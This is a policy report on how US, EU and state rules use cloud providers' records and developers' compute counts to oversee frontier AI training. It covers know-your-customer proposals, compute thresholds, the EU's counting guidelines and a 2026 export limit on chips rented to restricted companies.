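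The order imposed duties on developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act. The cloud providers' duty was based instead on the president's emergency powers, so it covered only foreign customers.

### Identity checks in the January 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, published its proposed rule for cloud providers on 29 January 2024. According to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the rule would carry out two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, called for checks on foreign customers' identity to address foreign hackers' use of rented American servers. Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training.

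A rule proposed by the Department of Commerce, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require every US provider of rented infrastructure to have a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, along with the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would then check the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

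A beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. If five foreign investors each owned 20 per cent, none would meet the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to work out whether any of them exercised substantial control.

These checks had no compute threshold. They would have applied to free trials and single virtual servers as well as whole clusters, and the bureau intended its definition of infrastructure to include services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers. Egan and Heim had wanted identity checks only for the few customers able to train a frontier model. The bureau proposed them for all foreign customers because a hacker may need only one cheap server. That made sense for cybersecurity, but most of the rule's cost would have had nothing to do with frontier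 AI.

A provider could have avoided the identity checks by persuading the department that it had a sound programme for deterring abuse, but it would still have had to report training runs.

Foreign resellers, which rent US infrastructure and sublet it to others, would also need identification programmes. A US provider would have to give the department a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed its failings. Resellers would also report large training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports on. Without these requirements, a provider could know the reseller's name but nothing about the company using the chips. But the bureau, partly in response to comments, excluded foreign subsidiaries from its definition of a US provider, so a customer who rented from one might have fallen outside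 the rule.

### When a provider would "know" about a training run

A provider would have had to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The term, which the bureau borrowed from export law, includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability. Investigators can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider could therefore have knowledge without reading a customer's code, for example if the customer's engineers described their planned model in a sales meeting. It could not protect itself by telling its sales staff to stop asking about customers' plans.

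The rule covered any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model. In three of its examples, the provider has plenty of information:

- A foreign company signs a contract to train a model whose technical specifications meet the department's conditions.
- A US company invests in a foreign one, partly in the form of computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
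- A US company trains a model for a foreign customer and realises partway through that it will meet the conditions.

None of the examples covers a customer who rents many machines without saying what they are for, which is the hard case for a provider that can see only how much computing power is used.

A foreign laboratory might lease 40,000 H100s for 90 days without saying why. The chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations at peak speed, or about 1.05 × 10^26 at 34 per cent utilisation. If "could result" means that the customer has enough computing power, the provider has all the information it needs when it signs the lease. If it means that the customer probably intends to train a large model, the provider needs further evidence, such as a conversation, a job advertisement or a steady pattern of network traffic.

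The broader reading would fit the records providers keep, but it would also produce many reports about customers who were not training anything large. A year's lease of about 3,200 H100s is enough for 10^26 operations at the chips' peak dense 16-bit rate, so a foreign company running a chatbot on 4,000 of them would be reported. If the department had kept the order's interim conditions, the laboratory with 40,000 chips would not have been reported under either reading, because its cluster was too small to meet them.

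The rule contained no compute threshold. The department planned to set one in separate notices and update it as technology changed. It also asked for suggestions of "red flags" that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large model. In export law, a red flag is a circumstance that should make a seller investigate before going ahead. A contract for tens of thousands of connected accelerators would be an obvious candidate. The department later used a similar red flag in a January 2025 export rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces the red flag, which concerns cloud providers that help certain foreign-headquartered companies train models subject to export controls.

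### Certifying facts that only the customer has

The main objection to the rule is that it would have required providers to certify things they do not observe. Providers would have had 15 days to file a report, certified as "true, correct, and complete". The table compares the report's contents with a provider's own records when it rents out whole servers.

| Item in the report | What the provider has |
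|---|---|
| Customer's identity, payment details and internet addresses | Its own records, after the identity checks |
| Model of accelerator | Its own records |
| Estimated operations in the training run | A rough total for all the customer's work, from chips and hours |
| Start and end dates of the run | The dates of the lease, which may be much longer than the run |
| How the customer stores and protects the trained model's parameters | Nothing, unless the customer explains |
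| Incidents in the past four years in which somebody gained unauthorised access to model parameters or code | Nothing about the customer's own systems, unless the customer explains |

The objection is weak against the duty to notice a run, because the definition of knowledge depended on facts the provider already had or was avoiding learning. It is much stronger against the contents of the report, because a provider could ask its customer about past thefts but could not check the answer, and would still have to certify it as complete. The department could have solved most of this problem by letting the provider certify that it had accurately passed on the customer's answers.

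The penalties made the problem more serious. The department said that a provider would be in violation if it made false statements or failed to report a transaction that it knew or "should know" about. It expected unintentional violations to lead mainly to civil penalties and deliberate ones to possible criminal charges. A cautious provider would probably have reported every large foreign lease and heavily qualified each report, leaving the department with a list of big customers and little idea which of them were training frontier models.

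Each year, providers would also have had to submit a certification describing the tools they used to detect large training runs. The rule did not specify what the tools should measure or how accurate they had to be, so one provider could have described power sensors and another a question on its order form.

### What commenters said about the cloud rule

The bureau asked for comments on identity checks in September 2021, when only the order on foreign hackers existed and AI training was not yet part of the plan. It received 21 comments and summarised them in the 2024 proposal. Many commenters supported record keeping across a wide range of services, and some wanted investigators to have better access to data that European privacy law had made harder to get. Others said that skilled hackers would evade the checks. Most expected substantial costs, and several wanted providers to be free to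 adapt the checks to their own risks. Some warned that the power to cut off foreign customers would drive business to providers based abroad.

Commenters reported that providers collected no uniform set of data from new customers, although they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. In response to concern about burden, the bureau dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers and let each provider choose its own method of verification.

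After the 2024 proposal added training reports, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the bureau to leave them out for now. Its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommends going ahead only with customer identification, and working with providers to keep it effective and affordable. One reason is that the bureau would first have to establish whether a model had "potential capabilities" that could be used in cyberattacks.

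Detecting a training run is a different problem from predicting what the model will be able to do. A provider with a perfect classifier would know that a customer was training a large model, but not whether the model would be good at finding flaws in software. Even the developer may not know until it tests the model. The order avoided this problem by using 10^26 operations as a stand-in for capability.

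### Quarterly reports in the September 2024 proposal

The bureau's next proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 (RIN 0694-AJ55). It would have placed the duty to report on the companies that had the information, by making the order's requirements for developers and cluster owners routine.

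A US company would notify the bureau by email each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months of the notice's due date. The bureau would then send questions about the training, the company's security measures, the ownership of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying the bureau.

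Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large cluster would also require a notice. The bureau kept the threshold of 10^20 operations a second but changed the other conditions:

- The network had to be faster than 300 gigabits a second, up from 100.
- The machines no longer had to be in one data centre, so two linked sites could count as a single cluster.
- The peak speed had to exclude the shortcut of skipping multiplications by zero.

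Excluding the shortcut removed the lowest of the three H100 figures. The figure could still be either about 51,000 or about 101,000 chips, because the bureau still did not specify a number format. It did specify that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which is how chip makers usually calculate peak speed. Without that rule, two companies counting differently could have reported totals that differed by a factor of two.

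The proposal defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the proposal did not specify whether pre-training and a later stage of reinforcement learning counted as one run or two. A developer that used 0.7 × 10^26 operations on each stage would have had to report only if the two counted as one run.

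This proposal was far easier for cloud providers to comply with than the January one, because they would report their own clusters and would not have to guess what customers were doing. But the government would learn less. The bureau was not required to ask for the names of a cluster's tenants, although it could add questions. It was also unclear whether a developer that leased an entire cluster had "come into possession" of it.

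The bureau could still have compared the two kinds of report. If a provider declared a cluster of 150,000 H100s and no developer declared a large run, the bureau would have had reason to ask how the chips were being used. Providers also have tenants' names and chip-hours. Reporting these would have made the comparison much more useful, because the bureau could have checked whether a developer's declared total was possible on the machines it had rented.

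The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is around 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one employee. The claim that the rule would burden small businesses was therefore hard to defend at those thresholds.

The Defense Production Act was an awkward legal basis for the reporting requirement. The Act is meant to keep American industry ready to supply the country's defence, so the bureau presented the reports as a survey of the defence industrial base. It argued that the government needed to know whether US companies were producing models that the armed forces and their suppliers could use, and whether those models were reliable and secure. This argument justified collecting information, but the proposal would not have let the bureau stop or delay a training run,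 whatever companies reported.

Some supporters of the proposal wanted it to go further. Chaudhry (2024) asked for fuller quarterly reports on safety tests and a confidential channel for employees to contact the government in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Any system of self-reporting makes the government depend on the developer's honesty, a weakness that an employees' channel would address. Chaudhry also asked for a chip registry, an idea that Heim and colleagues had raised.

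### Cluster operators under California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations a second and a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

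The operator would have to identify the customer and its business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have to keep records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. If a customer repeatedly came back for that much compute, the operator would have to repeat the checks each time.

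These duties suited a provider's records better than those in the federal proposal of January 2024. The amount of compute triggered them, and the provider could calculate that from chips and hours. The provider would then ask about the purpose and make a judgement, but would not have to certify details of the customer's security. The shutdown duty applied to all of the customer's resources, which a provider can withdraw, so the provider did not have to find and stop one particular model. The bill covered domestic as well as foreign customers.

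The cost condition was harder to apply. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, in which case the bill would not have covered the model, but under Epoch AI's assumptions the same run would cost more than $100 million. The bill left the developer to assess the cost, so an operator would have had to ask the developer for its figure or make its own estimate.

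Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was objecting to the use of compute and cost as measures of danger, so even perfect metering by providers would not address his concern.

### After the revocation

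President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Neither of the Commerce Department's rules had become final. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the January and September 2024 rules as proposed but not enacted. Its entry for the September rule is *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

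The department had nevertheless collected some information while the order was in force. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act. The survey did not need a new regulation, so it was much easier for the government to question a few developers directly than to build a reporting system around their suppliers.

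The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the legal basis for the cloud rule's reports on AI training and for its specific duty to make foreign resellers check their customers. The rule's identity checks came mainly from the 2021 order on foreign hackers. In March 2026, a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and listed the 2021 order among the steps taken to deal with it. The department could therefore still require providers to identify foreign customers, but it would need new instructions or another legal basis to make them report what those customers train.

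Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI, followed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the 2023 order, but describes its oversight of frontier models as voluntary and says it does not require licensing or advance approval. Under such a scheme, a developer can choose to show its model to the government, but a cloud provider has no new duty to report how much computing power the developer rented.

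## How developers must count training compute under EU and US state law

The EU, California and New York attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of operations. They leave the counting to the developer, which knows the model's design and what each job was for. A regulator who doubted a developer's figure might want to compare it with the cloud provider's records. This would be hard because those records cover everything the customer did, while the legal count covers only one model.

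### The EU's presumption above 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are models about as capable as the most advanced ones and able to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. (The Act calls the company that puts a model on the market its "provider", which is not the same as the compute provider that owns the chips.)

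These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. The duties cover models offered in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a covered model may have been trained on machines on another continent.

The European Commission set out the EU's counting rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

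### What the EU count includes

Developers should generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The table applies this rule to work that might run on a developer's chips, all of which would use chip-hours that a cloud provider records.

| Work | In the EU count? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Anything that directly updates the model's parameters counts |
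| Generating synthetic training data | Yes, unless the data are public | Data that the developer throws away also count |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes | |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No | |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No | |
| Evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | No | They do not improve the model |
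| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what the staff learn |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | |

Several of these rules do not match the distinctions that a provider can draw from outside. Generating synthetic data is inference, but a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations for all 100. By the same logic, the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning should count. A provider that used a classifier to exclude inference from its total would therefore leave out some operations that the Commission wants counted.

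Under the EU's rules, the compute used to train a larger "parent" model does not count toward the total for a model distilled from it. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations training a large model, then 10^24 training a small one to imitate it. If the developer releases only the small model, the large model's training adds nothing to the small model's count.

A chip's performance counter would record more operations than the legal count when the chip repeats calculations. Chips often discard intermediate results during the forward pass to free memory, then calculate them again for the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they perform about a third more operations than the developer has to report.

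### From parameters and tokens to chip-hours

Developers may count from the hardware, with the same formula of chips, time, peak rate and utilisation that Heim and colleagues use, or from the model's architecture. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes made in training by the number of operations in each pass. For large dense language models, which use every parameter for every token, the guidelines give an approximation:

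**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only part of the network, the developer would count only the parameters in use. A model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would need roughly a tenth of the operations it would need if it used them all.

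Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is more than three times the EU's threshold. To find out what a provider's records should show for the same run, divide by the number of operations that one chip performs in an hour:

**chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600)**

With H100s at their dense 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the result depends heavily on utilisation.

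| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.1 million | 21 days |
| 50% | 20.2 million | 42 days |
| 35% | 28.9 million | 60 days |
| 15% | 67.4 million | 140 days |

If the provider's records show fewer than the 10.1 million chip-hours in the top row, the developer cannot have done the whole run on that provider's chips in 16-bit arithmetic. The developer must have used other machines, used numbers with fewer bits, or miscounted.

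A regulator will be more worried about counts that are too low, and comparing the declared count with the provider's records is a weak check on those. Suppose the developer of this model declared 0.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and its provider recorded 28.9 million chip-hours. At 35 per cent utilisation, the declared run would have used only a quarter of those hours. The developer could say that the rest went to experiments, and the regulator could not disprove this from the provider's billing records.

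Developers may use any method to estimate training compute, but they must document their assumptions, and the result must be, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer could therefore honestly report 7.7 × 10^24 operations for a model that was just over the threshold. A provider's estimate based on 34 per cent utilisation would fall within this margin only if the true utilisation were between about 24 and 44 per cent.

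The Commission's own examples show how easily an estimate can fall outside that margin. For one language model, the guidelines take 370,000 H100-hours from the developer's published description and assume 50 per cent utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If the true utilisation was below 35 per cent, the error exceeds the margin. Epoch AI's utilisation range for pre-training goes no higher than 35 per cent, though Epoch AI chose it for the H800, which has slower memory and connections than the H100.

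Under the guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, but the guidelines do not specify which of a chip's peak rates developers should use. A developer could still undercount 8-bit training by using the chip's 16-bit peak rate.

### Notice and later modifications

A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model passes the threshold or it knows that the model will. Developers often have to do this before training starts, because the guidelines expect them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run. The guidelines expect this because developers have to plan the run and reserve compute in advance. The cloud provider also records that reservation, so the new lease should appear in its records at around the same time as the developer's notice.

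The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. For the example model, the figure would be 3.6 × 10^25. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute as long as the model is in use, because its own later fine-tuning adds to the total. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer.

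If another company modifies a released model and the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission normally treats that company as the developer of a new model. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or about 9.6 million H100-hours at 35 per cent utilisation.

If a company modifies a model with systemic risk and cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Some companies will face a lower limit because the original developer kept its figure secret. The Commission expects few modifications to reach either limit for now, and says the rule is mainly for the future.

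A cloud provider could not apply the one-third rule using only its own records, because they do not show whether a customer is modifying an existing model or how much compute was used to train the original.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid the law by switching to integer arithmetic.

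This definition adds together the compute used for pre-training and reinforcement learning, whether or not they belong to one run, which avoids an ambiguity in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. It does not mention synthetic data, merged models or distillation, so a developer near the threshold has much less guidance than it would in the EU.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

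New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopts California's definition of covered models. The governor signed the amendments that made this change on 27 March 2026. They also added California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

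Dropping the cost test, which SB 1047 had also included, made the law easier to apply. The 400-billion-parameter model would fall under the EU's rules but neither state's. Its developer would need about 80 million H100-hours at 35 per cent utilisation to reach 10^26 operations.

### One model's training and one customer's total

A cloud customer's total compute can far exceed the training compute of any one model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's finances that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. It estimates that the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released over roughly the same period cost about $500 million, or about 7 per cent of that total. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute that year, so its suppliers' records would have covered nearly all of this spending.

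At $2 per H100-hour, the general industry price according to Epoch AI, that sum would pay for 3.4 billion chip-hours. Even at 15 per cent utilisation, the chips would perform 1.8 × 10^27 operations, which is 18 times California's threshold and 180 times the EU's. A regulator would learn that OpenAI could train frontier models, but not how many it had trained or how large they were.

The 7 per cent is a share of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations, because they keep the chips busier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final runs took 9.6 per cent of its research and development spending. If those runs used the chips at 35 per cent utilisation and other research used them at 15 per cent, the final runs would account for about 20 per cent of research operations. The EU's count could be higher still, since it includes the operations used to generate private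 synthetic data, which Epoch AI leaves out of the final runs.

For a smaller laboratory, the mismatch can determine which side of a threshold the estimate falls on. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, disclosed spending $216 million on research compute from mid-2024 to mid-2025, all of which Epoch AI says went to outside suppliers. At $2 an hour for H800s and 15 to 35 per cent utilisation, that would buy between 5.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations, well over the EU's threshold and possibly over California's. But Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only 12.3 per cent of the spending. On the same assumptions, those runs used between 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^25 operations in total, so it may be that no single model reached even the EU's threshold.

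A regulator could not correct for this by applying a standard discount to every customer's total, because the proportions vary too much. Epoch AI's figure for MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is 22.6 per cent, nearly twice Z.ai's. The split also changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, whereas research took the larger share in 2024.

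Anthropic still spends most of its compute budget on things other than serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. At least 66 per cent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them between these purposes.

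Training compute can fall from one model to the next while the developer's total use of cloud computing rises. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's suppliers would have recorded more use in 2025, when GPT-5 was released. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Provider records would still remove much of outsiders' uncertainty about training compute. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. A regulator with the provider's assignment records would know how many chips OpenAI held and when, and would need to ask OpenAI only how it had used them.

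### Whether an authority can get the provider's records

None of the three laws gives an authority a specific power to demand a cloud provider's records to check a developer's count. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for its documentation and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Article 91 does not mention the developer's suppliers. A company such as Google, which trains its own models on its own machines, would have to answer as a developer, and the request could cover its internal usage records.

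The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It could ask a developer for its cloud invoices, job logs, parameter count and token count, then calculate training compute once from hardware use and once from the parameter and token counts. If the invoices showed 60 million chip-hours and training the declared model accounted for 15 million, it could ask for logs of the other 45 million. This would be a far better check than the provider's records alone, because the developer's logs can show what each job was for. But the developer would supply all the figures being compared, and the Commission would need the cloud company's cooperation to confirm that the invoices were complete.

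Evaluations of the model are less useful for checking a compute count. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* describes when the EU's AI Office may conduct them, including when a developer's answers are insufficient to assess compliance. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. The code could confirm the model's parameter count, but the number of training tokens would have to come from the training records.

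Developers have good reason to answer accurately, since the Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model withdrawn from the market. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.5 billion, 3 per cent of which would be about $135 million. California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, and New York's amendments cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

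California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made checking easier by requiring cluster operators to keep records on their largest customers for the attorney general, but SB 53 has no such requirement. An attorney general could probably still use general powers to subpoena a cloud company's invoices during an investigation. New York's RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that authority to make developers explain how they counted compute, but a law about developers is a weak basis for demanding records from a company that only rents out chips.

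## The US limit of November 2026 on computing power rented to Chinese and other restricted companies

The limit in a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is based on the number of chips, not the number of operations. If a data centre outside the United States supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, the data centre or the companies that sell it chips may need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A cloud provider can apply this limit using its records of which customer holds which chips, the most reliable records it has. For most customers, it does not need to estimate utilisation or recognise a training run.

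### Renting what they could not buy

In the early 2020s, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. In October 2023 the bureau also barred exports of such chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. It did not say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that merely rented time on it. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China. Smugglers probably also took some of the chips to China.

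The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule also covered the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, along with the control on model parameters.

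In January 2026, the US government reopened a way for Chinese companies to buy some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy* (2026) allowed case-by-case licences for chips in the same class as Nvidia's H200, with conditions on remote access to them. The same month, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict Chinese companies' cloud access to American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticised "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to achieve.

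### When a data centre or its supplier needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section, 744.24, to the export regulations. A company that sells advanced chips needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or any of the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is restricted too.

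The licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If the owner of a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and later rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved. The owner then needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies operating data centres abroad get no exception.

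The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, as the National Law Review article points out, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could still rent a large cluster in Arizona without this licence. The Commerce Department's abandoned proposal of January 2024 would have required the US provider to identify such a customer and report any large training run.

The limit applies to the total computing power that a company rents in one data centre or across several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and that the links can be purely digital. A company that rents 500 chips at each of two such sites therefore counts as renting 1,000. Executive Order 14110 had counted only machines in a single data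 centre.

It is less clear whether several customers' chips count together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a restricted company and advises providers to keep a total for each customer group. WilmerHale describes it as applying to access by restricted "companies", in the plural. If five unrelated Chinese companies each rented 200 H100s at one site, none would exceed the limit alone, but together they would.

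Data centres that supplied more than the limit before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, they face unspecified "future export restrictions". The bureau will consider applications case by case.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, counted as chip makers usually count them, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For Nvidia's H100, using 16-bit numbers, this gives

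989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so multiplying the speed by the number of bits gives the same result for both. This removes the ambiguity over number formats in the 2023 order.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a restricted company can rent up to 757 H100s at one site without exceeding the limit. The National Law Review article includes the same calculation for newer hardware.

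| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low compared with earlier rules. The 2023 order would have required reports only from owners of clusters about 133 times as large, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, each year without a licence, so a customer that bought the full amount for three years could have owned about 5,100 chips. The new limit caps how much a restricted company can use at one time and does not grow each year.

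To see how much training the limit permits, suppose a Chinese company rents 758 H100s for a year and uses them at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak:

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of utilisation. The rate in the middle row is optimistic for most developers, and the rate in the bottom row is the lower end of Epoch AI's range for pre-training.

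| Utilisation | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 × 10^25 | 5 months | 4.2 years |
| 40% | 9.5 × 10^24 | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 15% | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.8 years | 28 years |

Even with 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, which no real training run achieves, reaching 10^26 operations would take more than two years. A limit on capacity therefore restricts how much training a company can do, without anyone having to measure the computing power each run uses.

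The limit of 758 chips applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a company that rents chips at several unconnected sites can have more than that in total.

A capacity limit can also allow a large computation while stopping a much smaller one. If a restricted company rented 10,000 H100s for one day, it would be far over the limit but could perform only about 3.4 × 10^23 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. A company that rented 750 H100s for a year would stay within the limit and perform 27 times as many operations. A provider can enforce the limit with an ordinary quota, though.

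The limit still allows restricted companies to train smaller models. With 758 chips, a company could complete the 370,000 H100-hours needed for the European Commission's example model in about 20 days. The rule can keep a restricted company from training one of the largest models of the day at a single site, but a specialised model with dangerous abilities may need far less computing power than the limit allows.

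### An older limit based on share

The bureau also says that a 2023 licence requirement, in section 744.23, already covers some rented capacity. This requirement covers different customers from the November 2026 limit because it applies when a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that the company uses more than half of the total compute.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | More than half? |
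|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No (9.5 million) | Yes |
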